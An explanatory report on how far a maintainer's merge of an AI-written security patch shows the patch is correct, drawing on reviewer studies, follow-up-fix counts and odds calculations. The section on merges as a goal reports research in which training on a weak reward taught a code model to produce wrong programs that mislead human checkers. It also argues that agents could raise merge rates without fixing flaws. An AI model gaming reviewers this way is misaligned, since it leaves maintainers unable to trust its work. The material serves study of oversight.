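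Seven of the participants in the eye-tracking study compared the labelled code with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, to check whether the AI had done what it was asked. A maintainer can similarly compare a security patch with the vulnerability report. This works if the report describes the whole flaw. If it describes only the first function that reads colours, a patch to that function alone will match the report but leave the rest of the flaw unfixed.

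### Whether explanations help

Reviewers like the fluent explanations that often come with AI-written patches. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked Master's students and professionals to choose between two patches, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for each of four real Java vulnerabilities. The researchers kept the answers of 79 students and 14 professionals.

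Participants preferred patches that seemed correct, made clear how the flaw was fixed, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install. After each choice, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two patches. Some participants then switched to that patch, and a few admitted a bias against AI.

This experiment measured preferences, because the researchers had already tested all eight patches and checked them by hand. It can't show whether a clear explanation would have persuaded people to accept a wrong patch. One of the four vulnerabilities involved the same confusion between similar directory names that remained in plexus-utils after its first fix, so an incomplete patch for that vulnerability would have been a useful test.

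As an attention check, the researchers asked eight simple questions about the patches, such as the name of a newly added method, and excluded anyone who got at least five wrong. That removed 26 of the 119 people who had agreed to the use of their data. Most participants were students earning bonus points, so maintainers would probably do better, but the result shows that a completed review form is weak evidence of careful reading.

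An AI reviewer can also explain its verdict on someone else's code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), fuller explanations increased software engineers' trust in the AI reviewer without making them more likely to follow its recommendations. The group given the most elaborate explanations reported the highest trust but rejected more recommendations than the other groups did.

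The experiment didn't include deliberately wrong recommendations, so it couldn't test whether the explanations helped people catch them. According to the paper, testing this would take a larger experiment with both correct and flawed recommendations, in which reviewers receive no explanation, only review feedback, or a full explanation.

Research on AI advice in other settings gives some idea of what to expect from code reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes five experiments in which people engaged more with the AI's answers when checking them was easier or the stakes were higher. It also cites a broader literature review that concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

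By that standard, a paragraph saying that an agent has fixed the root cause is of little use to a maintainer. A list of every function that reads a colour count, marking the ones the patch changes, would be more useful. The maintainer could search the code for functions missing from the list, and finding one would be a concrete reason to reject the patch.

### How far the results apply to maintainers

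Maintainers have advantages over the people in these experiments. They know the project, they usually have a description of the vulnerability, and their users will suffer if they get it wrong. Braz and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for developers reviewing changes to projects they work on every day, because people pay closer attention when more is at stake.

The experiments were easier than real code review in other ways. The code was short and self-contained, and participants didn't have dozens of other reports waiting. Most people who opened the online studies never finished them. The researchers kept results from 146 of 472 people in 2021 and 150 of 522 in 2022. Those who stayed may have been more motivated than average.

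None of the experiments gave maintainers a mix of complete and incomplete security patches for their own projects, so the detection rates can't be converted directly into the share of wrong patches that maintainers would merge. A maintainer who reruns the proof of concept will almost certainly notice a patch that doesn't stop the original attack, and should be better than the participants at spotting a badly written check. Knowing the code helps a maintainer find a flaw in a second function only if it makes them think of that function.

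## What happens to security fixes after they are merged

Some mistakes that tests and reviewers miss are discovered after the merge, when a user complains, a researcher rereads the code or an attacker bypasses the fix. The project then merges a *follow-up fix*, which corrects the earlier one. Counting follow-up fixes gives a minimum for how many merged patches were wrong, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Researchers have counted follow-up fixes for human-written security fixes and for AI-written code of all kinds, but those counts don't separate out AI-written security fixes.

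### How often people's own fixes fail

A common estimate is that about 7 percent of security fixes are incomplete and about 5 percent do harm. Both figures come from Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, who collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They estimated the failure rates in four steps:

1. They searched each project's history for later changes whose descriptions mentioned the vulnerability or the original fix. In all, 22 percent of the vulnerabilities had more than one change.
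2. They set aside vulnerabilities whose changes had all arrived within 24 hours, assuming that the developers had split one fix into pieces. That left 440, or 14.2 percent.
3. They read the changes for 50 of the 440, chosen at random. In 26 cases the first fix was incomplete, and in 17 it had caused a new error. Four of the cases had both problems.
4. They applied those shares to the 14.2 percent, which gives 7.4 percent incomplete and 4.8 percent harmful.

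Li and Paxson read only 50 cases, so the share of fixes that were incomplete could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 9 percent, and the share that were harmful from 3 to 7 percent. The survey by Li and colleagues adds the two estimates and puts defective patches at about 12 percent, but four cases were both incomplete and harmful, so the sum counts them twice. Counting them once gives about 11 percent. The survey also describes the harmful fixes as introducing new vulnerabilities, whereas Li and Paxson counted any new error that needed a later correction.

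Li and Paxson regard their figures as underestimates, since a follow-up fix may not mention the original and the newest fixes had had little time to fail. The 24-hour rule probably lowers the figures further. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) started from 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches and examined all 1,646 records that listed more than one patch. Qi, Li and Wang judged the first fix incomplete in 641 cases and found that it had introduced a new bug in 119. In 336 (65 percent) of the 518 incomplete fixes for which they report timing, the last patch came less than a day after the first. Li and Paxson would have excluded those cases under the 24-hour rule, treating each as one fix in several pieces.

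The 641 incomplete fixes are 2.6 percent of the 25,113 vulnerabilities. This is lower than Li and Paxson's 7 percent partly because Qi, Li and Wang relied on the public vulnerability database, whose staff rarely update an entry when a later fix arrives. When Li and Paxson searched the projects' own histories as well as that database, the share of vulnerabilities with several changes rose from 11.5 to 22 percent.

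Many of these mistakes are tiny. In the Linux kernel's XFS file system, developers added a check that a number read from the disk did not exceed a maximum. But the program stored the number in a form that allows negative values, so a very large number could turn negative and pass the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later. Another kernel fix was meant to reject invalid names for network devices. The function that checked each name returned zero or a positive number if the name was valid, but the fix accepted only zero, so the kernel refused most valid names.

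According to Qi, Li and Wang, nearly all the first fixes that added a new vulnerability came from highly experienced people, typically a project's founder or a core developer. They probably write a large share of security fixes, so this doesn't mean experience makes fixes worse. But knowing a project well evidently doesn't prevent these mistakes, and maintainers rely on that same knowledge when they review an agent's patch.

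Fixes for ordinary bugs fail too. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied incorrect fixes in large commercial and open-source operating systems. Li and Paxson cite a failure rate of 15 to 25 percent from that work and 9 percent from a study of three Java projects. Their own rates for security fixes are similar or lower, but they don't conclude that security fixes are safer than other fixes, because their method misses many failures.

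### Gaps that last for years

The plexus-utils maintainers accepted an incomplete fix in 2016 and didn't correct it until 2025. The 2016 check allowed a file to be unpacked only if its full path began with the intended directory's path. The 2025 version added the separator that marks where a directory name ends. The table applies both checks to three archive entries, with `/tmp/x/target` as the intended directory.

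| Archive entry | Where the file lands | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs/a.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/docs/a.txt` | accepts | accepts |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | refuses | refuses |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | accepts | refuses |

Only the third entry separates the incomplete fix from the correct one. Someone independently rediscovered the problem, and it received its own entry in the public catalogue, CVE-2025-67030, nine and a half years after the first fix.

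Iranmanesh and colleagues found the same missing separator in other projects' official fixes while checking 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. Team members wrote new attacks for each vulnerability and ran them on the version the project had declared fixed. At least one attack still worked for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities.

The researchers then looked up what had happened to these gaps and could settle the history of 23, in 19 projects. The projects had closed 14 of them, a median of just over two years after the official fix. In 12 of those cases, the closing change or the issue it resolved named the same defect, so the developers had closed the gap deliberately. The other nine gaps were still open in August 2026, between one and a half and ten years after the fix that should have closed them. One is in a widely used tool that scans software for vulnerable components.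 The researchers have reported all nine to the projects.

The 40 percent figure covers only vulnerabilities that the researchers could rebuild and attack, so it is not a general failure rate for official fixes. Some of the gaps may also be out of an attacker's reach in practice, because the test attacks call a library function or a command-line tool directly. The researchers reran the attack on the later version for only eight of the 14 closed gaps. Even so, nine of the 23 gaps with a known history had never led to a follow-up fix, so a count of follow-up fixes would not have included them.

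The estimates for human-written fixes differ partly because the researchers looked for failures in different ways. The 12.5 percent in the table comes from Trail of Bits, whose engineers rechecked their clients' fixes.

| Source | How the failures came to light | Share incomplete |
|---|---|---:|
| Qi, Li and Wang | Several patches in one public record | 2.6% |
| Li and Paxson | Later changes that mention the flaw or the first fix | 7% |
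| Trail of Bits | Engineers recheck each fix | 12.5% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | New attacks on the fixed version | 40% |

The rate rises as the search becomes more thorough. The four groups of fixes differ too much for the search method to explain the whole increase, but the low figures at the top clearly depend on how limited the searches were.

Some of the gaps arise because developers overlook other copies of the same mistake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* that incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel typically stayed hidden for two to seven months. One of the three common causes was that developers had not checked similar modules. When the researchers searched for unpatched modules that resembled patched ones, they found two more cases. A patch that adds the colour limit to only one of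 the picture library's two functions would be incomplete in the same way.

### When attackers find the gap first

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before the developers have released a fix. Google's Project Zero team studies these attacks, many of which exploit variants of previously patched flaws. A quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public, according to Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021). Stone (2022), a member of the team, counted at least nine variants of patched flaws among the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022. Four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. For all of 2022, 17 of 41 zero-days were variants of patched flaws, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*.

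Several of the earlier fixes had been incomplete. In Windows and in the Chromium browser, developers had blocked the path the original exploit took but left the root cause in place, and attackers reached it by another path. Apple's fix for an overflow in iOS had checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Chromium's fix for one of the 2022 zero-days was itself incomplete and needed a second fix.

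Later changes can also undo a correct fix. In a separate post, Stone (2022) traces a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed correctly in 2013 but reintroduced in 2016 when they merged another change to the same code. Attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022.

These counts cover only flaws that attackers used, so they don't measure how often patches fail. Vendors may merge thousands of security fixes in a year when attackers get around 17 of them, which would be well under 1 percent. The counts do show that attackers return to patched code, and open-source projects make this easy. Li and Paxson found that more than half of the vulnerabilities in their collection were fixed in the project's public code over a week before they were publicly announced. Anyone watching the project could study the fix during that time, and an attacker could learn from an incomplete one which part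 of the program to examine.

### Follow-up fixes to merged agent code

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, did a similar count for AI-written code. They followed 6,774 merged agent PRs from the AIDev dataset, in 891 projects with at least 500 stars, and compared them with 5,044 merged human PRs.

For each merged PR, the researchers looked for a bug-fixing PR that the project merged within the next 30 days and that changed at least one of the same files, not counting routine files such as changelogs. Many of these later PRs had nothing to do with the earlier one, so two people labelled a sample and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest, deciding whether each later PR corrected something the earlier one had introduced. One of the researchers checked 60 of the fixes the model had accepted and found that 54 were genuine.

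Of the 4,505 agent PRs with a full 30 days of history, 22.9 percent had a candidate fix and 4.5 percent had a verified one. Allowing for the model's mistaken acceptances lowers the verified share to about 4.1 percent. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

For a fair comparison with people, the researchers used only the period that both sets of PRs covered.

| | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
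|---|---:|---:|
| Merged in the shared period | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the 218 projects that had both kinds of PR, the odds of a verified follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The odds for agent PRs could therefore be only slightly higher or more than twice as high.

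The comparison accounts for the project but not for the size or difficulty of each change, so agents may have had different work. Their mistakes may also have been corrected more readily. The agent that wrote the original PR also wrote 69.6 percent of the verified fixes to agent code. A developer who can get a correction from an agent in a few minutes may fix small faults that a developer working by hand would leave alone, which would raise the agents' rate even if they made no more mistakes than human developers.

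The researchers also tested whether the agent PRs that later needed a fix could be told apart from the others at the time of the merge. They compared time under review, number of commits (saved sets of changes), amount of code changed after the first submission, and number of review comments and decisions. The two groups were nearly identical on all four measures. The PRs that later needed a fix had received slightly less review, but time under review made no significant difference when the researchers compared PRs within the same project.

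The number of commits was a more useful predictor within a project. A PR with ten times as many commits as another of similar size had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, perhaps because changes that are hard to get right take more attempts. This would rarely help with AI-written security patches, because they often arrive as one small commit. The changed code may be a better predictor. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a model that used it to predict which PRs developers would later modify. Given one PR that was later modified and one that was not, the model would identify the modified one about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

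This study covers all kinds of code, and its agents opened their PRs between December 2024 and July 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Security patches may also fail more or less often than other changes, so the 4.5 percent and the 1.62 may not apply to them.

### Why follow-up fixes undercount mistakes

A mistake appears in these figures only if someone notices it and fixes it before the researchers stop looking. The follow-up rate is therefore a product of two quantities:

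follow-up rate = share of merges that are defective × share of defects found and fixed in time

Very different defect rates can produce the same follow-up rate. If 15 percent of merged PRs are defective and people find and fix 30 percent of the defects within 30 days, the follow-up rate is 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent. It is also 4.5 percent if 5 percent are defective and people fix 90 percent of them, or if 45 percent are defective and people fix 10 percent. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums. They also point out that their method misses corrections made in a different file or in a PR that nobody classed as a bug fix.

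People are especially slow to notice an incomplete security fix, because the program runs normally for ordinary users and the proof of concept no longer works. Users soon complain about a fix that breaks something. In Li and Paxson's sample, the median time to correction was 33 days for harmful fixes and 181.5 days for incomplete ones. Their 24-hour rule excluded the quickest corrections, which raised both medians, but it doesn't obviously explain why one is more than five times the other.

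Suppose that 15 percent of merged security fixes are incomplete and that people close the gaps at a steady rate, with half closed after 181.5 days. Only about 11 percent of the gaps would close in the first 30 days, so 1.6 percent of all merged fixes would have a follow-up by then. If it took two years to close half the gaps, as the ones that Iranmanesh and colleagues traced suggest, about 3 percent would close in 30 days, and 0.4 percent of merged fixes would have a follow-up. A project that checked after a month could reasonably but wrongly conclude that its fixes almost never fail.

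The records that Qi, Li and Wang read seem to contradict this. Of the incomplete fixes with a known time span, developers had finished 93 percent within 30 days. But a public record tends to list the patches that existed when somebody wrote it, so it usually includes a correction made the next day and omits one made two years later. Developers probably catch many omissions while they are still working on the problem, and the ones they miss can last a long time.

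### Copy Fail and freenginx

Two documented failures from 2026 involve fixes written by maintainers, although both come from a study of AI-written patches by Mierczuk and colleagues. One of the six vulnerabilities in the study was *Copy Fail* (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw that let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater privileges. It became public on 29 April 2026.

The kernel maintainers' first fix, which reversed an earlier change, contained an off-by-one error (a count or limit that is wrong by one), and they corrected it in a second commit. flyingpenguin gives these details in a polemic against the study and reports that the same error appears in 129 of 400 patches by GPT-5.5 and 119 of 383 by Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers found these 248 patches by comparing each patch with the corrected fix, so the count doesn't depend on the study's unreliable AI graders.

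Nearly a third of each model's patches thus repeated the maintainers' mistake. The researchers had excluded patches that seemed to draw on the official fix, so the most likely explanation is that the models, like the maintainers, restored the older code along with its error. If so, the mistake was easy for both people and models to make. A maintainer's approval is weaker evidence in such a case, because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake is less likely to notice it in someone else's patch.

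The second failure was in freenginx, a web server derived from nginx. Its maintainers had a patch from Trail of Bits but released their own fix instead. According to flyingpenguin, a client could crash the server by triggering an error in the maintainers' version. A tally of merges would count the outside patch as a rejection and the faulty fix as a success. The error doesn't show that the rejected patch was correct, since a project can have good reasons to rewrite a patch and still make a mistake.

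flyingpenguin concludes that the human success rate in the study was zero out of two. But these two fixes are known because something went wrong with them, so they can't be used to estimate how often people succeed.

Mierczuk and colleagues also examined two patches from the Patch the Planet campaign. They present the patches as examples of AI-written work whose limitations their testing tool would have helped identify. Engineers work alongside the models in that campaign, so a fault in a patch may come from an engineer or a model.

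Neither these cases nor the larger studies give a failure rate for merged AI-written security patches. That rate matters most for judging a merge, and it has to be inferred. Li and Paxson's figures describe security fixes from before AI agents existed, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed agent-written code but did not separate out security changes, and the benchmark error rates come from patches that no maintainer had merged.

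How often merged AI-written security patches fail would also be hard to work out from existing records. A security advisory may identify the earlier fix that failed, but a reader also needs to know whether an agent wrote that fix. OpenAI's Codex doesn't sign its commits, which appear under the developer's own account, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2 percent of them carried any sign of the agent. A reliable study would have to list AI-written security patches as projects merge them and then attack each one, whether or not anyone had reported a problem with it.

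### When the merged fix is the answer key

Researchers who test AI agents usually compare the agents' patches with the fix that the project merged, which they treat as correct. If that fix is wrong, an agent that makes the same mistake can get full marks. This happened with Copy Fail. The graders had instructions to treat the maintainers' fix as correct, and according to flyingpenguin, they received the first version without the correction. That may be why they overlooked the error in most of the agents' patches.

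A faulty reference can also count against a better patch. Suppose a benchmark used the 2016 version of plexus-utils as its reference and an agent wrote the check that the project adopted in 2025. The reference program would unpack the entry `../target_EVIL/f`, and the agent's program would refuse it. A test that compares the two programs' behaviour would record that the agent had broken a legitimate function. If the benchmark treated an input as an attack only if the reference blocked it, its attacks would not include this entry, and an agent that repeated the 2016 mistake would pass.

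Such a benchmark can't show how reliable merges are, because it treats the merged fix as correct. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem in PatchBench by discarding faulty reference fixes and removing unrelated changes from the rest.

Iranmanesh and colleagues gave each agent's patch two scores, one for attacks that the official fix stops and one for attacks that it misses. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 with a single attempt at each repair, blocked an average of 78 percent of the attacks that the official fix stops. On the 40 vulnerabilities whose official fix had a gap, it blocked an average of 42 percent of the attacks that the fix misses. Some of its patches therefore stopped attacks that the merged fix misses and that a conventional benchmark wouldn't have tested.

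Software that learns to recognise vulnerable code is also often trained on the assumption that a patch is complete. Its developers label code from before the patch as vulnerable and code from after it as safe, but the second label is wrong if the patch was incomplete. Qi, Li and Wang trained seven older detection models on vulnerabilities with a single patch, then tested them on code from just before and just after the last patch in a series. Every model was right less than half the time. The models often gave the same answer for the original, partly fixed and finished code, which differ by only a few lines. The study excluded large language models because the fixes might have been in their training data.

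Sometimes a vulnerability record doesn't point to the right patch. In 127 of the records that Qi, Li and Wang read, the listed changes included the one that had introduced the vulnerability. In another case, a user told a project that its vulnerability record linked to the wrong commit, and the organisation that had issued the record offered to correct it. The developer replied, "I don't care much about the bookkeeping", and the link wasn't corrected.

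## How much a merge should raise confidence in a patch

The studies of merged code don't give a failure rate for AI-written security patches, but a short calculation shows what that rate depends on. It needs three quantities:

- *p*, the share of submitted patches that are correct;
- *s*, the chance that maintainers merge a correct patch;
- *f*, the false acceptance rate, which is the chance that they merge a wrong one.

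Out of all submitted patches, a share *ps* is correct and merged, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and merged. The share of merged patches that are correct is therefore

P(correct given merged) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The same rule is simpler in odds, the number of correct patches for each wrong one:

odds after the merge = p / (1 − p) × s / f

A merge multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*, so that ratio measures how much the maintainers' decision adds. The figures in this table are invented.

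| p | s | f | s/f | Correct share of merged patches |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 7 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1 | 50% |

For the top row, suppose a campaign submits 200 patches, half of them correct. Maintainers merge 70 of the 100 correct patches and 35 of the 100 wrong ones, so 70 of the 105 merged patches, or 67 percent, are correct. If *p* is 0.9, 95 percent of the patches the same maintainers merge are correct, but 90 percent of the submitted patches were already correct. A campaign's merged patches can therefore be mostly correct mainly because the campaign checked its own work before submitting.

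When *s* equals *f*, a merge should not change confidence in a patch. It should lower confidence if *f* is larger than *s*, which could happen if incomplete fixes look shorter and tidier than complete ones.

Greater suspicion doesn't by itself make a merge stronger evidence that a patch is correct. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most reported less initial trust in AI-written PRs than in human-written ones but described largely the same range of checks for both. If distrust halves both *s* and *f*, maintainers merge half as many patches, and 67 percent of the merged patches are still correct.

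### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

In benchmarks, between 26 and 46 percent of AI patches that had passed a first check were wrong, so *p* is roughly 0.54 to 0.74 for patches that get no further screening. The nearest figure for *s* is the 68 percent of merged human patches that maintainers accepted again, though those patches weren't chosen for being security-related. None of the studies covered so far measured *f* for maintainers judging security patches.

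The overall merge rate can't supply it. That rate equals *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and many combinations give the same total. Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers merged about 54 percent of agents' vulnerability fixes. If 60 percent of those fixes were correct, all of these cases would fit:

| s | f | Merge rate | Correct share of merged patches |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.54 | 0.54 | 54% | 60% |
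| 0.70 | 0.30 | 54% | 78% |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 54% | 94% |

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both *s* and *f* for three Claude 5.5 models, which reviewed 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but stronger tests, followed by a recheck of the labels, classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

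At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 33 of the 35 correct patches and 25 of the 55 wrong ones. That makes *s* 0.94 and *f* 0.45, so its approval roughly doubled the odds that a patch was correct. At low effort it accepted 37 of the wrong patches, and its approval multiplied those odds by 1.4. If a sixth of submitted patches are wrong, high-effort review raises the share that are correct from 83 percent of those submitted to 91 percent of those accepted. If half are wrong, the share rises from 50 to 67.5 percent.

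The labels are open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable approvals. The recheck also changed 11 labels after the reviews were finished, and with the original labels the high-effort ratio is about 1.5. The patches were also ordinary bug fixes. A maintainer who knows the project may do better than a model seeing it for the first time.

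The closest evidence on merges by human maintainers comes from patches meant to make programs faster. *Merged, Not Measured* reran 30 merged patches of this kind, all written by AI agents. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the improvement, three improved speed less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or slowed the program down. Fourteen also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One sped up a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, but the new version let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active.

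The researchers also reran 23 rejected fixes, and the claimed gain held up in six. They warn against comparing the rejected fixes with the merged ones, so the two groups are not a sound basis for calculating *s*/*f*. The researchers chose the merged fixes because they were practical to test and the rejected ones because they reported a measurement, then applied different standards to each group.

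### Why tests and review can't be multiplied

Suppose a project's tests let through 40 percent of wrong patches, and its reviewer, working alone, would also accept 40 percent. If the two checks were independent, only 16 percent of wrong patches would pass both. But the reviewer may judge a patch by rerunning the PoC that the tests already include, in which case the checks are not independent and more than 16 percent could pass both.

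In a hypothetical set of 100 correct and 100 wrong patches, assume that all the correct ones pass both the tests and the maintainer's review. The tests stop 60 of the wrong patches. The reviewer reruns the proof-of-concept exploit already used in the tests on the other 40, sees no crash and accepts them all. The share of correct patches is 100 out of 140 both before and after review, so in this example a merge adds no confidence beyond what the tests already gave.

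| | Wrong patches merged | Correct share of merged patches |
|---|---:|---:|
| If the checks were independent | 16 | 86% |
| If the reviewer reruns the same PoC | 40 | 71% |

The correct calculation uses the reviewer's error rate on patches that have already passed the tests:

odds after both = odds before × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong) × P(merge | correct, passed) / P(merge | wrong, passed)

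In the example, the last fraction is 1, so the review adds nothing. A reviewer who also traces the faulty function's callers would reject some of the 40, which would raise the fraction above 1. But even a careful reviewer will usually have a higher *f* on these patches than on wrong patches in general, because the tests have already removed the obvious failures.

Two checks can overlap almost completely. In 734 results from Le and colleagues, only one patch passed the developer's test but failed the PoC, so running the PoC on a patch that has already passed that test adds almost no information.

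Tests that arrive with a patch can be even weaker evidence. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the PR's own tests could be run on the unpatched code for 28 of the merged fixes, and for 17 of those they passed without the fix. Passing such tests gives a reviewer no evidence that the fix works.

An AI reviewer may also remember the same published fix as the AI that wrote the patch. Shen, Zhang and Wang report that Opus accepted 71 percent of wrong patches when it relied on its memory of Django's official fix, compared with 46 percent in its other reviews. Those patches might have been harder to judge, or Opus might have accepted wrong patches because they resembled the official fix.

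### What happens when merges become the goal

Merges are an attractive way to score an agent because projects produce them anyway and they reflect a real person's decision. But an agent or a campaign could get better at winning merges without getting better at fixing flaws. In the formula, *f* would rise while *p* stayed the same.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed that training can teach a model to mislead people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers first observed that people checking short programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. They then imitated this habit when training a small code-writing model, rewarding each program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

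Ten students judged programs that the model wrote before and after the training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, although the programs' correctness barely improved. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

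The students were just as careful with the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test. With *p* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.7, an increase in *f* of that size would lower the share of approved programs that were correct from 70 to 59 percent.

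When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, its programs became more correct, and the incorrect ones misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from the weak reward, not from training itself.

This was a small model solving programming puzzles, and its reward was a stand-in for human approval. Applying the result to agents trained on merged security patches is an argument by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because an incomplete fix can also earn a reward for "the PoC no longer crashes and the maintainer merged it". Le and colleagues similarly argue that training a model on patches that passed a benchmark without being correct teaches it to write more superficial fixes.

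A campaign could also raise its merge rate a great deal without training anything, by sending the same patches to projects that accept agent PRs more readily. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects that had previously merged at most 40 percent of agent PRs accepted 33 percent of the agents' performance fixes, while projects that had merged over 90 percent accepted 84 percent. Peralta and colleagues warn that merge rates can reflect a project's workflow and its reviewers' corrections as well as the agent's behaviour.

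Polishing patches is another route. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) lists code style, formatting, failed tests and insufficient test coverage among the reasons for rejection. An agent that learned to avoid these problems would produce more maintainable patches, and the added tests might catch some mistakes. But better formatting would raise both *s* and *f*.

### The case for trusting merges

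Maintainers know things that tests don't cover, such as which odd inputs users depend on and why an earlier developer wrote a function a certain way. They also reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass a benchmark's tests, even after allowing for inconsistent decisions. If they reject the wrong patches in that group at a higher rate than the correct ones, *s*/*f* is above 1.

Some evidence suggests that maintainers' choices reflect real differences between patches. In *Merged, Not Measured*, an AI judge compared 40 pairs of performance fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same project and agent. The judge wasn't shown the outcomes, and it picked the merged fix in 33 pairs. However, its reasons were more about readability, modest claims and avoiding needless new code than about hidden errors, and some of these public PRs may have been in its training data.

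The formula also treats a patch as fixed, although review can change it. Siddiq and colleagues cite a study of 157 projects in which about 45 percent of merged Claude Code PRs were revised before merging. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Peralta and colleagues saw far fewer revisions, so the amount of revision evidently varies between agents and projects.

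Suppose reviewers in the first example had corrected 10 of the 35 wrong patches before merging them. Then 80 of the 105 merged patches would be correct, or 76 percent instead of 67. Merge statistics don't count these repairs separately as maintainers' work, and they include patches that a person had to finish among the agent's successes.

These are good reasons to think that a merge by an attentive maintainer is some evidence that the patch is correct. They support a ratio above 1 more strongly than they support any particular number.

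### Where the ratio should be high or low

A merge should raise confidence most when a mistake would be visible in the changed lines or would conflict with something the maintainer knows. For example, a PHP maintainer who remembers that `range()` accepts a mix of numbers and strings has a good chance of rejecting a patch that forbids it. A merge is much weaker evidence that a fix is complete when the flaw can also be reached through code in another file. The same merge can therefore be decent evidence that a patch keeps the program's behaviour but poor evidence that it closes the flaw.

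The ratio is also likely to be low when people merge their own agent's work, as they often do. In one case from *Merged, Not Measured*, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio waveforms, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to save the results of a calculation for reuse, but it never set the field it checked for saved results, so the program still repeated the calculation.

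A project that merges almost everything can't have a high ratio unless nearly all its submissions are correct. If a project receives 100 patches, half of them wrong, and merges 96, it has merged at least 46 of the 50 wrong ones. The ratio is then at most 1.09, and at most 52 percent of the merged patches are correct. This merge rate is realistic. In the projects most willing to merge agents' work, 96 percent of Codex's performance fixes were merged, and 97 percent of those merged fixes had no third-party review.

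A project may have a low merge rate because it rejects agents' PRs whatever they contain, so a low rate doesn't prove that the project is selective. At crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated results. Nobody approved the PR, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

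A merge should raise confidence most when the project decides on each patch individually, someone other than the submitter approves it, and that person uses evidence the agent didn't have. For a security fix, the best such evidence comes from searching for other ways to reach the flaw.

### An audit that would measure the missing rate

Researchers could measure the correct share of merged patches directly by attacking a random sample of them. A sound audit would work as follows:

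1. List AI-written security patches as projects merge them, and draw a random sample from the list.
2. Match each one with a human-written security fix from the same project and period, for a similar type of flaw and of similar size.
3. Remove the authors' names, the discussion and any later history, so that the examiners don't know who wrote a patch or whether anyone has since corrected it.
4. Give every patch the same attack budget, for example one day of an expert's time and a set amount of computing for fuzzing.
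5. Count a defect only when an examiner can demonstrate it with a working attack, a new flaw or a broken legitimate use.

The time allowed for examining each patch has to be fixed in advance. If examiners spend longer on the AI patches because they expect to find more problems there, they will probably find more.

To estimate a defect rate of about 20 percent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, the audit needs

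n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 patches

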